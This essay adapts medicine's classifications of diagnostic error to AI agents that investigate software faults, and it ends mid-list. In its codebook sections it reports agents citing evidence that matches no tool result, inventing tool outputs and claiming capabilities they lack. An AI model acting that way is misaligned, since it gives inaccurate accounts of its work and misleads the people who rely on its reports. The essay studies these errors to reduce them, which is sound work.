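# Using medicine's classifications of diagnostic error to describe and reduce misjudgments by AI agents

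## How physicians and AI agents reach a wrong conclusion

A diagnostic error is a missed, wrong or unintentionally delayed diagnosis. Physicians and psychologists have studied these errors for decades, sorted their causes into categories, and tried remedies such as checklists and planned pauses. AI agents, which are language models that work on a task over many steps, now carry out similar investigations. For instance, an agent looking for the cause of a software failure queries one system after another until it settles on an answer. Agents, like physicians, can settle on the wrong cause, sometimes after checking very little, so medicine's categories and remedies might be useful for them too.

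The neurologist Newman-Toker (2013), in *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong*, puts typical estimates of the diagnostic error rate in clinical practice at 10 to 15%. The rate depends heavily on a patient's symptoms. He cites error rates of 4% for strokes with traditional symptoms and 64% for strokes with non-traditional ones.

The definition of diagnostic error is imprecise. The US National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) counts as an error any failure to reach an accurate and timely explanation of a patient's health problem, or to communicate that explanation to the patient. Giardina, Hunte and colleagues object in *Defining Diagnostic Error* that nobody has properly defined the standards for "accurate" and "timely". The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) adds that missed and delayed diagnoses overlap, since a diagnosis counts as missed only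 once somebody has found it. It also concedes that judging whether an error occurred depends partly on hindsight.

### Closing too early and holding on too long

A physician usually reaches a diagnosis through repeated steps. The National Academies committee describes a cycle in which the physician gathers information (by interview, examination, tests or consultation), interprets it, and forms a working diagnosis. The differential diagnosis is the list of explanations still under consideration, and it usually starts broad and narrows as findings come in. When one or two candidates remain, the physician should verify the leading one by checking that it accounts for the signs and symptoms and fits the patient. Throughout, the physician judges whether the information is sufficient. Treatment can reasonably begin before the diagnosis is certain, once the doubt is small enough for a good decision.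 Whether stopping early is an error therefore depends on what the physician left unexamined.

Premature closure is settling on a conclusion before considering reasonable alternatives or needed evidence. Anchoring is adjusting an early impression too little when later evidence arrives. The two often occur together, and UCSF CODEX's *Primer 3*, a teaching text on clinical reasoning, lists them in a single row of its table of biases, but either can occur without the other. A physician who glances at a rash, names a disease and sends the patient home has closed prematurely but has not anchored, because no later evidence arrived. If a physician instead orders tests for weeks and explains away every result that counts against the first guess, that is anchoring while the investigation is still open.

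AHRQ's Patient Safety Network published a case in which both happened, with commentary by Newman-Toker. A previously healthy 44-year-old man came to hospital after two days of headache and difficulty finding words. His neurological examination was normal, but brain scans showed masses that suggested cancer or infection. A biopsy then showed evidence of vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. The team consulted specialists in infectious disease, rheumatology and neurology, and provisionally diagnosed vasculitis of the central nervous system. They started him on steroids and cyclophosphamide, a drug that suppresses the immune system, and discharged him when his symptoms improved.

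Over the next month he felt well, but repeated MRI scans showed the lesions progressing. Because he felt better, his physicians tapered the steroids. Another scan showed further progression, and they still did not revisit the diagnosis. Four months after his first visit, he came to the emergency department disoriented and struggling to speak and understand speech. A second biopsy found glioblastoma multiforme, an aggressive brain cancer. He had surgery and chemotherapy and then declined rapidly. A later review of the records found that the clinicians had gradually come to treat the provisional diagnosis as certain, and to record it that way in the chart, even though the scans were by then evidence against it.

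Newman-Toker thinks it was reasonable at first to treat the patient for vasculitis on a provisional diagnosis, because vasculitis explained all the recent symptoms and carries a risk of stroke. The team erred later, when it stopped considering other diagnoses and anchored on vasculitis despite the scans. He suspects that the team made too much of the patient's improvement on steroids, which also relieve symptoms in people with brain tumours by reducing the swelling around them. Poor communication also contributed, because the treating team never properly learned that the pathologist had been unsure.

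The point about steroids has a simple arithmetic form. For two rival explanations, Bayes' rule gives

odds after the finding = odds before × P(finding | vasculitis) / P(finding | tumour)

Suppose (the figures are invented) that the team began with odds of 2 to 1 for vasculitis over a tumour, and that 80% of vasculitis patients and 70% of tumour patients feel better on steroids. The improvement multiplies the odds by about 1.14, which raises the probability of vasculitis from 67% to just under 70%. Although improvement is common with vasculitis, it is very weak evidence for it because it is nearly as common with a tumour. Suppose also that lesions keep growing in 20% of treated vasculitis patients and 90% of tumour patients. If the findings are independent, the one scan showing growth lowers the probability of vasculitis to about 34%.

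Everyone who judged this case knew how it ended, and a single case cannot show that the order of the evidence made any difference. *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested the effect of order. The researchers gave 58 fourth-year medical students 12 written cases, some of which contained a striking but misleading detail. For example, a patient with liver cirrhosis had once had surgery for prostate cancer, and a student might wrongly answer that the cancer had come back. The researchers put the detail at the beginning of the case, put it at the end, or left it out. On a scale from 0 to 1, mean accuracy was 0.27 without the detail, 0.17 with it at the end and 0.11 with it at the beginning, though the last two did not differ significantly.

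Reading time is the more telling result. Students who met the misleading detail at the start of the case read faster, at 0.44 seconds per word compared with 0.49 without it, while a detail at the end made no significant difference. This is consistent with students making up their minds early and skimming the rest, but it doesn't prove that they did. Students were told to work quickly and that first impressions are often correct, which may have encouraged this behaviour. Al Essa and colleagues also acknowledge that students may have read on only to confirm their first idea. They argue that premature closure results from placing too much confidence in an early, biased hypothesis, and is not itself a bias.

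### Agents, runs and traces

An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools and reading their results. A tool might be a database query, a file search or a command that restarts a server. Software around the model passes its requests to the tools and returns the results. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to final answer. The trace is the written record of the run: the agent's stated reasoning, its actions and what the tools returned. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a "trial" and uses "transcript" as another word for a trace. Model outputs vary between attempts, so a developer has to look at several runs to know how well an agent does a task. Anthropic warns that mistakes can propagate and compound within a run, since later steps build on earlier ones.

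Failures of cloud software are a natural place to see this, because finding their cause is diagnosis in all but name. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, gave language models the alerts from a failing system and asked for the three most likely causes. In one of their set-ups the model worked in a loop. It wrote a thought, called a tool, received an observation, and used that observation in its next thought. The researchers also required a stated reason for every tool call, so the reason stands in the trace next to the action. Medical records are rarely so obliging: Newman-Toker lists poor documentation of clinical reasoning among the things that make diagnostic errors hard to measure. (Whether an agent's stated reasons are its real ones is a separate problem.)

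In an invented example, an online shop's checkout service stops responding at 14:05, and an agent has to find out why.

- The agent's first query asks for memory use and returns 94%. The agent writes that the service has a memory leak, a fault in which a program keeps claiming memory and never releases it.
- Its second query returns the memory graph for the past day. The line is level until about 14:00 and then jumps. A leak more often produces a slow climb, but the agent writes that the graph confirms the leak.
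- The agent gives "memory leak" as its final answer, and the run ends.

At 13:58, an engineer had sharply cut the number of database connections the service could open. Requests piled up in memory while they waited for a connection, so the high memory use was a consequence of the fault. The agent could have found the change with one query to the log of configuration changes, but it never opened that log, which is premature closure. Its reading of the graph is anchoring. The 94% figure was weak evidence because a leak and a connection shortage would both produce it. The patient's improvement on steroids was weak evidence for the same reason, since more than one condition would produce it.

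The agent's first guess was reasonable. In one of the two sets of failures that Riddell and colleagues used, high memory use was the fault in 40 of 152 cases, although the researchers had adjusted the mix. Real incidents can also share symptoms but have different causes. *Diviner* (2026), on investigating failures in large-scale infrastructure, describes a class of incidents that all began with rejected requests and crashing processes. The cause could be a failure in another service, a test or a surge of traffic, a software or configuration change, or incompatible requests, and each called for different evidence and a different fix. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), on software faults in autonomous heavy vehicles, describes a system that splits each investigation among several analysts working in separate sessions. Its stated reason is that agents tend to stop at the first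 explanation that fits, but this is a rationale for the design, not a measurement of how often they do so.

### What the two investigations share

The hospital case and the outage have the same form. Evidence arrives in sequence, and the investigator chooses some of it, because each result influences what they ask for next. Several explanations could fit the same findings, and the investigator has to decide when to stop investigating.

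That last decision is easy to overlook because it is usually implicit in giving an answer. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) treats it separately for AI systems that investigate accidents, vehicle defects and server outages. Such a system has to decide what the cause is and whether the evidence at hand establishes it. Official investigators often conclude that the evidence is not enough and close their reports with the cause undetermined. Some physicians have likewise proposed "not yet diagnosed" as a formal status for a patient. An agent can get one of these decisions right and the other wrong. If the checkout service really had a leak, the same agent with the same two queries would have given the right answer, but it would still have skipped the log.

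The standard for enough evidence differs a good deal between medicine and AI agents' work. A brain biopsy can injure the patient, and the National Academies committee warns about too much testing as well as too little. An agent can read a change log with almost no effort or risk, so leaving it unread is harder to justify than a physician's decision to hold off on a second biopsy.

Whether medicine's categories describe agent errors is a separate question from whether its remedies reduce them. For the categories to describe agent errors, reviewers who read the same trace independently would have to agree on whether it contains, for example, anchoring, and the label would have to help explain why the run failed. Testing a remedy means comparing an agent that uses a checklist or a pause with the same agent without one. Even if a label fits what reviewers see in a trace, the matching remedy may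 not work, because it has to act on whatever produced the error.

Medicine usually explains how physicians reach wrong conclusions with dual-process theory. *A universal model of diagnostic reasoning* (2009) describes it as the predominant approach to emerge from two decades of psychological research on judgment. The theory distinguishes fast thinking (System 1, or Type 1), which recognises patterns automatically, from slow thinking (System 2, or Type 2), which is deliberate and takes effort. UCSF CODEX's example of fast thinking is the "doorway diagnosis", in which the physician recognises a classic presentation almost on sight. Writing out the evidence for and against each item in the differential diagnosis is slow thinking. If a patient's symptoms match one familiar disease closely enough, fast thinking may supply the diagnosis with no slow thinking at all. Remedies such as the diagnostic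 time-out, a planned pause to reconsider a diagnosis before acting on it, are meant to bring in slow thinking at that moment. They take time, so UCSF CODEX advises keeping them for risky situations such as the handover of a patient between teams. The theory does not fully explain physicians' errors. Slow thinking cannot supply knowledge that the physician lacks, and according to *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, people adjust too little from an anchor even when they reason deliberately. It is even less certain that a language model has anything corresponding to the two kinds of thinking, so a pause that helps a hurried physician may do nothing for an agent.

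## Choosing a medical classification of error

Reviewers need a list of errors to look for before they can mark errors in a trace. Physicians have built several such lists for different purposes, so the choice of list largely determines what reviewers can find. Of the four best-known lists, one is for sorting the causes of an error, one for locating the step that failed, one for naming the bias involved, and one for deciding whether there was an error at all.

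### Sorting the causes

Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, traced the causes of 100 diagnostic errors involving internists, who specialise in adult medicine. They found the cases through autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, hospital quality reviews and voluntary reports, then read the records and interviewed the physicians where they could. Ninety of the cases involved injury, including 33 deaths, so the proportions may not hold for milder errors.

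The scheme sorts the causes of diagnostic error into three groups. A no-fault cause is one the physician could not reasonably have overcome, such as a disease that appears in a very unusual way. A system-related cause lies in how the hospital works, such as a bad procedure or poor communication between teams. A cognitive cause lies in the physician's own work, and can be faulty knowledge, faulty data gathering or faulty synthesis. Synthesis means making sense of the information and checking the conclusion, so faulty synthesis includes premature closure.

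Seven of the 100 cases had only no-fault causes. In the other 93, the researchers identified 548 system-related or cognitive factors, nearly six per case. System-related factors contributed in 65% of all 100 cases and cognitive factors in 74%. Each of the 93 cases had at least one of the two, so 46 must have had both. Premature closure was the most common single cause, but inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

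That last result depends on how much the records showed. In *Diagnostic errors by medical students*, Braun, Zwaan and colleagues (2017) applied the same cognitive categories to much fuller records. They gave 88 medical students eight simulated patients with breathlessness. Software logged every screen of information the students opened, and after each case the students explained their diagnosis in writing. Of 704 diagnoses, 304 were wrong. The researchers attributed only 10% of these errors to premature closure, compared with 16% to inadequate knowledge and about 25% to inadequate skills, such as misreading an X-ray.

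Students know less than internists, so some of this difference is unsurprising. But the fuller record also let the researchers separate errors that look alike in a hospital chart. When a student skipped a crucial test, they could judge whether the student didn't know that the disease called for it, didn't see why it mattered for this patient, or had already stopped considering the disease. Braun and colleagues suspect that some of the internists' apparent premature closure was really missing knowledge that the records could not reveal. (Researchers still dispute how much error comes from bias and how much from missing knowledge.)

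The three-way split helps a hospital decide whether to improve its procedures or its physicians' reasoning. It works best when reviewers can interview the people involved, because a chart rarely records everything that happened. Some cases are hard to assign to one category. Schiff, Kim and colleagues, in *Diagnosing Diagnosis Errors*, give the example of a physician who forgets to ask a critical question after an interruption. The lapse is cognitive, but the working environment caused the interruption.

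### Locating the step that failed

Schiff and colleagues proposed a different approach, which became the Diagnostic Error Evaluation and Research (DEER) taxonomy. They borrowed the idea from medication safety, where researchers had made progress by splitting the work into steps, such as prescribing and dispensing, and asking which one failed. DEER has seven stages: access to care, history taking, physical examination, testing, assessment, referral and follow-up. A reviewer first decides at which stage the diagnosis went wrong, then picks a code for the specific error. The assessment codes include failing to consider the correct diagnosis, giving a competing diagnosis too much weight, and failing to recognise that the illness was urgent. The Betsy Lehman Center's *Diagnosis Error Evaluation and Research (DEER) Taxonomy* (2023) is a compact version for quick reference.

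*Diagnostic Error in Medicine* (Schiff, Hasan and colleagues, 2009) was the largest early test. It classified 583 errors that physicians reported having made or seen. Testing accounted for 44%, assessment for 32%, history taking and physical examination for 10% each, and referral for 3%. The most common single code was a failure or delay in considering the diagnosis, at 19%. Two of the investigators independently classified a sample of 60 cases and reached a kappa of 0.58 on where the process had failed. Kappa measures agreement between reviewers beyond that expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so 0.58 is moderate.

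These percentages describe the errors that physicians remember and are willing to report. In 68% of the cases, the reporting physician had watched someone else make the error, and the researchers had no medical records to check the accounts against.

Two of the reports show how DEER classifies an investigation that ended too soon. In one, a resident saw a patient with a thyroid lump and ordered only thyroid function tests. The results were normal, nobody followed up, and the patient had thyroid cancer. The researchers coded this as a failure to order a needed test, because a biopsy would have found the cancer. In the other, physicians assumed that a patient was bleeding from haemorrhoids and looked for no other explanation. The patient had colon cancer, and the researchers coded this as a failure to consider that diagnosis. Both cases look like premature closure, but DEER has no code for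 it, and the two errors fall under different stages. A team that wants to count premature closure would have to add its own code.

Testing and assessment are also hard to tell apart. If nobody ordered a test because nobody thought of the disease, the error could be classified under either stage. Schiff and colleagues chose a primary code for each case and added a secondary one in 31% of cases. They concede that separating the two stages can be difficult and may not reveal much about the error.

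### Naming the bias

The emergency physician Croskerry (2002) started from the physician's thinking. He catalogued thirty "cognitive dispositions to respond", his term for mental shortcuts and biases that can lead a physician to err, and proposed a strategy against each. *A Catalogue of Cognitive Dispositions to Respond*, adapted from a paper he published in 2003, has 32 entries, including anchoring, confirmation bias, premature closure and diagnosis momentum. In diagnosis momentum, a possible diagnosis comes to be treated as certain as it passes from person to person, as happened in the vasculitis case.

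According to a note to the catalogue, its entries overlap considerably. Five of them fit the agent that blamed a memory leak for the checkout outage, though its run had only two queries. The agent held to its first impression (anchoring), read an ambiguous graph as support (confirmation bias) and gave its answer without checking the change log (premature closure). It also went for the obvious explanation without giving others enough thought ("Sutton's slip") and stopped looking once it had found something ("search satisficing"). Another reviewer might reasonably have used only two labels for the same run.

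Reviewers often disagree about which biases a case shows, and a tally of their labels reflects their habits as much as the errors. The catalogue is more useful to a team that has found a recurring failure and wants possible explanations, each of which it then needs to test.

### Where the process failed or why the person erred

Researchers disagree over whether to use DEER or a catalogue of biases. Croskerry, Campbell and Petrie (2023), in *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis*, call DEER a helpful first step but object that it leads reviewers to proximal explanations, which identify the visible slip closest to the wrong diagnosis. Distal explanations are nearer to where the error began. For example, a DEER reviewer might record that the physician failed to elicit a critical piece of the patient's history. The distal explanation might be that the physician had anchored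 on a diagnosis and so saw no reason to ask.

The difference matters when fixing the problem. A better form should help physicians who skip questions because the form is badly laid out, but those who skip them because they have already made up their minds may fill in the new one just as carelessly. Croskerry and colleagues argue that the same errors are likely to recur until somebody explains them properly. They recommend a "cognitive autopsy", a review that tries to reconstruct how the people involved were thinking. They admit that this takes more time, produces less tangible findings, and needs someone who is trained in cognitive interviewing and knows biases well.

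In DEER's defense, a reviewer can observe a missing step but has to infer a bias. A chart shows whether anyone ordered a biopsy, but it seldom shows what the physician was thinking, which Schiff and colleagues found hard to reconstruct. Inferring a bias can also be circular. If the only sign of anchoring is that the physician failed to ask a question, then "anchoring" merely renames the failure it is supposed to explain. A reviewer needs separate evidence, such as a note in which the physician explains away a contrary result.

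This reply holds for most of DEER but not for the assessment stage. If a chart never mentions pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), the physician may never have thought of it, or may have dismissed it without writing anything down. A reviewer who codes "failure to consider the diagnosis" is guessing at the physician's thoughts, as is one who codes "anchoring". DEER therefore lets reviewers code errors in testing, examination and follow-up without such guesses, but it is as hard to apply as any other scheme to assessment, the stage that matters most to a study of reasoning.

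A reasonable compromise is to code the failed step in every case and name a cognitive bias only where the record contains evidence of the reasoning. The bias is still a hypothesis about the cause, and the code for the step remains valid even if that hypothesis is wrong.

### Deciding whether there was an error

The classifications described so far are used after someone has decided that a case contains an error. The Revised Safer Dx Instrument is a tool for making that decision. A reviewer reads the record of one episode of care and rates 13 items on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (Khan, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) explains that the ratings of the first 12 items don't produce a score. These items take the reviewer through the diagnostic process and inform the rating of item 13, which alone determines whether a diagnostic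 error occurred.

The instrument defines error as a missed opportunity to make a correct or timely diagnosis from the evidence available. *Accuracy of the Safer Dx Instrument to Identify Diagnostic Errors*, which covers the original version, adds that reviewers should treat the diagnosis as something that evolves, and that the physician, the care team, the system or the patient may have missed the opportunity. Graber and colleagues used a broader definition, under which a diagnosis can be an error simply because better information later showed it to be wrong. For example, a fatal heart attack without any earlier symptom that a physician could have missed is a no-fault error under the broader definition but not an error under Safer Dx. Error rates from the two schemes are therefore not comparable.

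The original instrument performed fairly well in primary care. According to AHRQ's *Revised Safer Diagnosis (Safer Dx) Instrument* (2022), researchers tested it on 389 patient records, including 129 in which they had already identified errors. It flagged 71% of the records with errors and correctly classified 90% of the rest as error-free. Of the records it flagged, 78% contained errors.

That 78% would not carry over to an ordinary sample, because a third of the test records contained errors. If only 15% did, the same sensitivity and specificity would give

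0.71 × 0.15 / (0.71 × 0.15 + 0.10 × 0.85) ≈ 0.56

so nearly half of the flagged cases would be false alarms. The revised version has a neutral midpoint on its scale, simpler wording and an extra question about follow-up, but as of January 2022 nobody had published a validation of it.

A more recent study suggests that a single reviewer is not enough. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) had two internists independently apply the revised instrument to the records of 347 Swiss hospital patients. A rating of 5 or more on item 13 counted as an error, 3 or 4 as unsure, and 2 or less as no error. The internists agreed on 86% of patients, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.43 because most patients plainly had no error and were easy to agree on. Both internists initially flagged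 18 patients. They disagreed on 48 others, and after discussion with senior colleagues the team judged that 32 of these also had an error. Most of the errors in the study were therefore identified only because two people reviewed the same record and discussed their disagreement.

### What an attributable fraction of 79% means

*Prevalence and Causes of Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Patients*, by Auerbach, Astik and colleagues (2023), shows what a team can learn by using DEER codes as well as deciding whether an error occurred. The researchers reviewed 257 patients admitted to eight academic medical centres with suspected COVID-19 between February and July 2020. For each patient, two clinicians used an adapted Safer Dx framework to decide whether a diagnosis had been missed or delayed. They also used DEER to mark faults in the diagnostic process, whether or not there had been an error.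 The researchers' version of DEER had nine groups of faults instead of seven, plus another for problems specific to the pandemic, such as physical distancing that limited an examination.

Thirty-six patients (14%) had a diagnostic error. Of the 51 patients with a fault in their clinical assessment, 32 had an error, compared with 4 of the 206 patients without such a fault.

An attributable fraction is the share of errors that would disappear if a given fault disappeared:

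attributable fraction = (errors observed − errors expected without the fault) / errors observed

The counts above give a rough estimate of this fraction. If all 257 patients had the error rate of those without an assessment fault (4 in 206), there would have been about 5 errors instead of 36. That is 31 fewer errors, or 86% of the total. Auerbach and colleagues adjusted for the other faults, since a patient with a poor assessment often had a poor history or the wrong tests as well, and got 79%, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 102%. Removing a fault cannot prevent more than 100% of errors, so the upper limit shows how imprecise an estimate based on 36 errors is.

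The figure differs from the share of errors in which reviewers found an assessment fault, which was 32 of 36, or 89%. It also doesn't predict the effect of a training programme, since no programme would remove every assessment fault. And it holds only if assessment faults cause errors, which the study's method leaves room to doubt. The same clinicians read each chart, decided whether there had been an error and marked the faults. A reviewer who has just concluded that the physicians missed a diagnosis will find it natural to add that they failed to consider it. The two judgments coincided so closely that the researchers ran a second analysis without the assessment category.

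In that analysis, removing faults in testing would have prevented an estimated 37% of errors, removing faults in history taking 29%, and removing faults in physical examination 20%. These figures cannot be added, because one error can involve several faults. Auerbach and colleagues say they cannot tell which faults caused which. Poor history taking may lead to a poor assessment, or a physician who never thinks of a disease may not ask about it. This careful study with DEER therefore did not answer Croskerry's question about distal causes.

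Pandemic faults were no longer significantly associated with error once the researchers adjusted for ordinary faults. Without that adjustment, the pandemic would have looked like a major cause, because 30% of patients with a pandemic fault had an error, compared with 9% of the others. The researchers could make these comparisons only because they had also coded the patients without errors. Nineteen of those patients had an assessment fault but no missed or delayed diagnosis.

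### Choosing and combining the schemes

For most purposes, Safer Dx and DEER together are the best place to start. Marx and colleagues used Safer Dx to decide whether each patient had an error, then DEER to locate the failures in the 52 who did. They found a failure or delay in considering the correct diagnosis in 77% of these patients. In the 2009 survey, the same DEER code accounted for 19% of errors. Much of the gap may come from the counting rule, because the survey counted each case once, under its primary code, whereas the Swiss reviewers could mark as many codes as applied. A team should choose its counting rule before it starts and compare its percentages only with those from studies that used the same rule.

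Marx and colleagues applied DEER only to confirmed errors. This is enough to list common failures, but it cannot show how often the same faults occur when the diagnosis is right. Finding out which faults make an error more likely requires coding the successful cases too, as the COVID-19 study did. Coding those cases also identifies investigators who skip an essential check and happen to be right. Safer Dx would not flag such a case, because nobody missed the diagnosis.

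The causes distinguished by Graber, Franklin and Gordon are worth adding when the surroundings may be at fault and somebody can investigate them. Croskerry's catalogue comes last, when a pattern of failures needs explaining. Applying any of the four schemes takes effort from people who know the subject. Khan and colleagues report that reviewing charts with standardised tools takes so much time and clinical skill that the tools are still used mainly in research and academic settings.

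| Scheme | Unit coded | Evidence needed | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of cause, from Graber and colleagues | Each factor that contributed to an error: no-fault, system-related or cognitive | The case record and, if possible, interviews with the people involved | Whether apparent premature closure was really missing knowledge, if the record is thin |
| DEER taxonomy | The step that failed, and what went wrong there | A record of each step, including tests, results and follow-up | Why the step failed |
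| Catalogue of biases, from Croskerry | A bias in the physician's thinking | Evidence of the reasoning itself, ideally from a trained interviewer | How common each bias is, because the labels overlap |
| Revised Safer Dx Instrument | A whole episode of care: error or no error | The full record of the episode | Why an error happened, or a careless process that still reached the right diagnosis in time |

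## Turning medical categories into codes for agent runs

Medicine's classifications refer to charts, examinations and referrals, none of which appear in an agent's trace. To use these classifications on agents, a team has to write a codebook, which is a list of errors, or codes, each with a rule for what the reviewer should look for in the trace.

### Matching categories to events

DEER, the taxonomy that classifies diagnostic errors by the step where they occurred, fits a software investigation fairly well. An agent's first queries correspond to history taking, because they establish what went wrong and when, and later tool calls correspond to tests. Assessment is the part of the trace where the agent names and ranks possible causes, and follow-up is where it checks whether the fix worked.

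A reviewer can observe many of these events directly, and a program can count some of them. *Error Analysis of Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning in LLMs on NeurIPS CURE-Bench Challenge* (Demirhan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of a system that had answered 2,079 questions about medical treatment. Using only standard logs and no human labels, the audit counted 342,515 tool calls that failed because a required parameter was missing.

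The table sorts the categories into those that keep their medical meaning, those that need a new definition, and those that exist only in medicine or only in agents.

| Category | What to look for in the trace | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Access to care | An alert that reaches the agent late or without key details | Redefine: the fault lies outside the agent |
| History taking | The first queries: which systems, over what period | Transfers |
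| Physical examination | Nothing | Medicine only |
| Testing | Tool calls made or omitted, and how the agent reads the results | Transfers |
| Assessment | The causes the agent names, their ranking and its reasons | Redefine: covers only what the agent writes down |
| Referral | A handover to another agent or a person | Redefine: state when the agent should hand over |
| Follow-up | A check that the fix worked | Transfers |
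| Anchoring | A claim that the agent keeps after a result counts against it | Transfers |
| Premature closure | A final answer without a needed check or a reasonable alternative | Redefine: exclude forced stops and answers that merely come first on the page |
| Fabricated evidence | A cited reading that matches no tool result | Agents only |
| Assumed tool output | A guess at what a tool would return, later treated as fact | Agents only |
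| Malformed tool call | A request that the software cannot carry out | Agents only |

Agent runs don't need a separate code for physical examination, because every finding reaches the agent through a tool, which makes examining the same as testing. They do need codes for invented results. Medical schemes are largely built on the assumption that a result in the chart came from a real test, but a reviewer can't assume this with agents. *TRAIL* (2025), a taxonomy of errors in agent traces, describes agents that invent tool outputs or claim capabilities that don't exist. Codes for these errors are relatively easy to apply, since the reviewer only has to search the trace for the result that the agent cites.

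Malformed tool calls are harder to place. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) separates system-level errors, such as a web page in a format the agent can't read, from task-level errors in the model's reasoning. It uses rules to isolate the system-level errors and a language model, guided by people, to judge the rest. This resembles the split that Graber, Franklin and Gordon made between system-related and cognitive causes, but the boundary differs, because a request that the software can't parse counts as a system-level error even though the model wrote it. A codebook has to assign such errors to one side, or one reviewer will blame the model and another the software.

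### A codebook built from cloud failures

Riddell and colleagues, whose study of cloud failures supplied an earlier example of an agent's working loop, wrote one of the most detailed codebooks for diagnostic work by language models. They had models diagnose each of 300 faults from two online systems in three ways: by reasoning and calling tools in a loop, by writing a plan and carrying it out, and, as a baseline, in a single pass without tools. They also varied the format of the input and withheld different kinds of alert. The 48,000 runs took 228 days of computing time.

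The study tested six open models from 2024 and 2025, with 3 billion to 104 billion parameters: Llama 3.2, Llama 3.3, two sizes of Qwen 3, Command R+ and a version of DeepSeek-R1. They are well behind current models, and they did badly. At best, one of the three guesses had the correct fault and location in 36% of cases on the smaller system and 9% on the larger one. The error rates are therefore weak evidence about today's agents, but the codebook and the method behind it are still useful.

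To build the codebook, the researchers read 30 outputs, chosen for variety, and drafted a definition and examples for each recurring problem. In each of seven rounds, a person and a language model both applied the draft codes to 20 new outputs, and the researchers added new kinds of failure and rewrote unclear definitions. They made only minor changes in the last round. The final codebook has 16 codes, but it may miss rare errors because it is based on only 170 outputs.

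Each entry contains a definition, signs to look for, a rule for marking the error and a scale of severity, and most include an example. Under the rule for fabricated evidence, for instance, the reviewer scans the alerts up to three times for each alert the model cites. If none matches, the reviewer marks the code and copies the model's claim with the words "no match found". The reviewer may mark as many codes as apply.

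GPT-5, which was not one of the models under test, applied the codebook to 3,073 traces. Two of the researchers then reviewed 30 of these and reported a kappa of 0.92, which is very high agreement. However, GPT-5's instructions describe the correct answer as "context only", which implies that it could see the answer while looking for errors.

The code called "anchoring" describes what medicine defines as premature closure. GPT-5 was instructed to mark it when a model had a chance to explore but gave fewer than two reasonable alternatives and went straight to a definite cause. Anchoring in the medical sense is closer to another of the 16 codes, "failure to update belief", which covers a model that keeps a claim after later evidence contradicts it. Rates of anchoring may therefore not be comparable between studies that use different marking rules.

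The rule also depends on the set-up. The task required three ranked causes, so every complete answer listed two alternatives to the leading one. GPT-5 had to judge whether those alternatives were reasonable, and whether the model had explored them or only filled in the list. The models also received all the alerts at the start and used tools mainly to learn how the parts of the system were connected. A rule that counts alternatives suits this set-up, but it would be less suitable for the checkout outage, where the agent's main failing was never opening the log of configuration changes.

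Counting tool use can reveal that kind of failing. The smaller Qwen 3 model used tools to explore the system in only 23% of its runs in the loop, compared with an average of about 95% for the other models.

### Which errors went with wrong answers

Riddell and colleagues used two measures to relate each error to the correctness of the answer. The risk difference is the share of correct answers among traces with the error, minus the share among traces without it. The relative risk is the first share divided by the second:

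risk difference = P(correct | error present) − P(correct | error absent)

relative risk = P(correct | error present) / P(correct | error absent)

Suppose 20% of traces with a given error reach the right answer, compared with 40% of traces without it. The risk difference is −20 percentage points and the relative risk is 0.5. On a much harder set of faults, the shares might be 2% and 4%. The relative risk would still be 0.5, but the risk difference would be only −2 points. It helps to report both, because the relative risk alone can make a tiny difference look large, and the risk difference can hide a halving of the success rate.

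Four errors had the clearest association with wrong answers:

- anchoring, by the rule of fewer than two alternatives
- stalled repetition, in which the model goes over the same plan turn after turn without progress
- arbitrary evidence selection, in which it pursues some alerts and ignores earlier or more frequent ones without giving a reason
- failure to update belief

For each of these errors, correctness was at least 15 percentage points lower when the error was present, and the relative risk was below 0.55. All except stalled repetition closely resemble medical categories, which is some evidence that those categories include errors that matter in agents too. But the errors may not have caused the wrong answers. A difficult fault could make a model both more likely to fixate on one idea and less likely to be right, and GPT-5 may have looked harder for errors when it could see that the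 answer was wrong.

Two of the codes were associated with more correct answers: relying on weak evidence, and blaming the component that reported a problem instead of the one that caused it. The researchers attribute this to their counting method, which marked an answer correct if any of the three guesses was right and an error present if it occurred in any of the three. A model could therefore give the right cause first and then add two poorly supported guesses. To avoid this, a team that scores only the leading guess should code only the reasoning behind that guess.

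The same code can also mean different things in different set-ups. In the loop, assumed tool output was associated with more correct answers (a relative risk above 1.49), but when the model planned first, it was associated with far fewer (below 0.22). Pooling the two set-ups would have hidden this difference. In the plan-first runs, 69% of the traces with this error also had a software failure, such as reaching the step limit, compared with 7% in the loop.

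### Three definitions of stopping too early

*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "premature closure" itself, for agents that answer questions about Chinese law. Of the 27 codes in its taxonomy, 19 concern the law and eight concern how the agent worked. It defines premature closure as settling on a conclusion before processing enough information, so that later reasoning only rationalises it. In its example, an agent decides on the criminal charge before reading all the facts and then cites only the statutes that support that charge.

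A reviewer may mark premature closure only if the agent, after committing to an answer, did not genuinely consider other options or counterexamples, and the trace contains no balanced analysis of the competing answers. Zhou and colleagues add that stating the conclusion first and then giving a complete analysis is not premature closure. Without this rule, a reviewer might mark every answer that opens with its conclusion, even though the order of a language model's sentences may be only a matter of style.

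*TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar error for models that solve grid puzzles, such as connecting numbered islands with bridges. "Premature commitment" means adopting a provably incorrect arrangement and keeping it for at least three steps. A language model checked 750 traces from DeepSeek V3.2 for this and ten other errors, and labeled 32% of the 455 traces that ended in a wrong answer as premature commitment. It could give each trace at most three labels, so the true share may be higher.

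These definitions can disagree about the same run:

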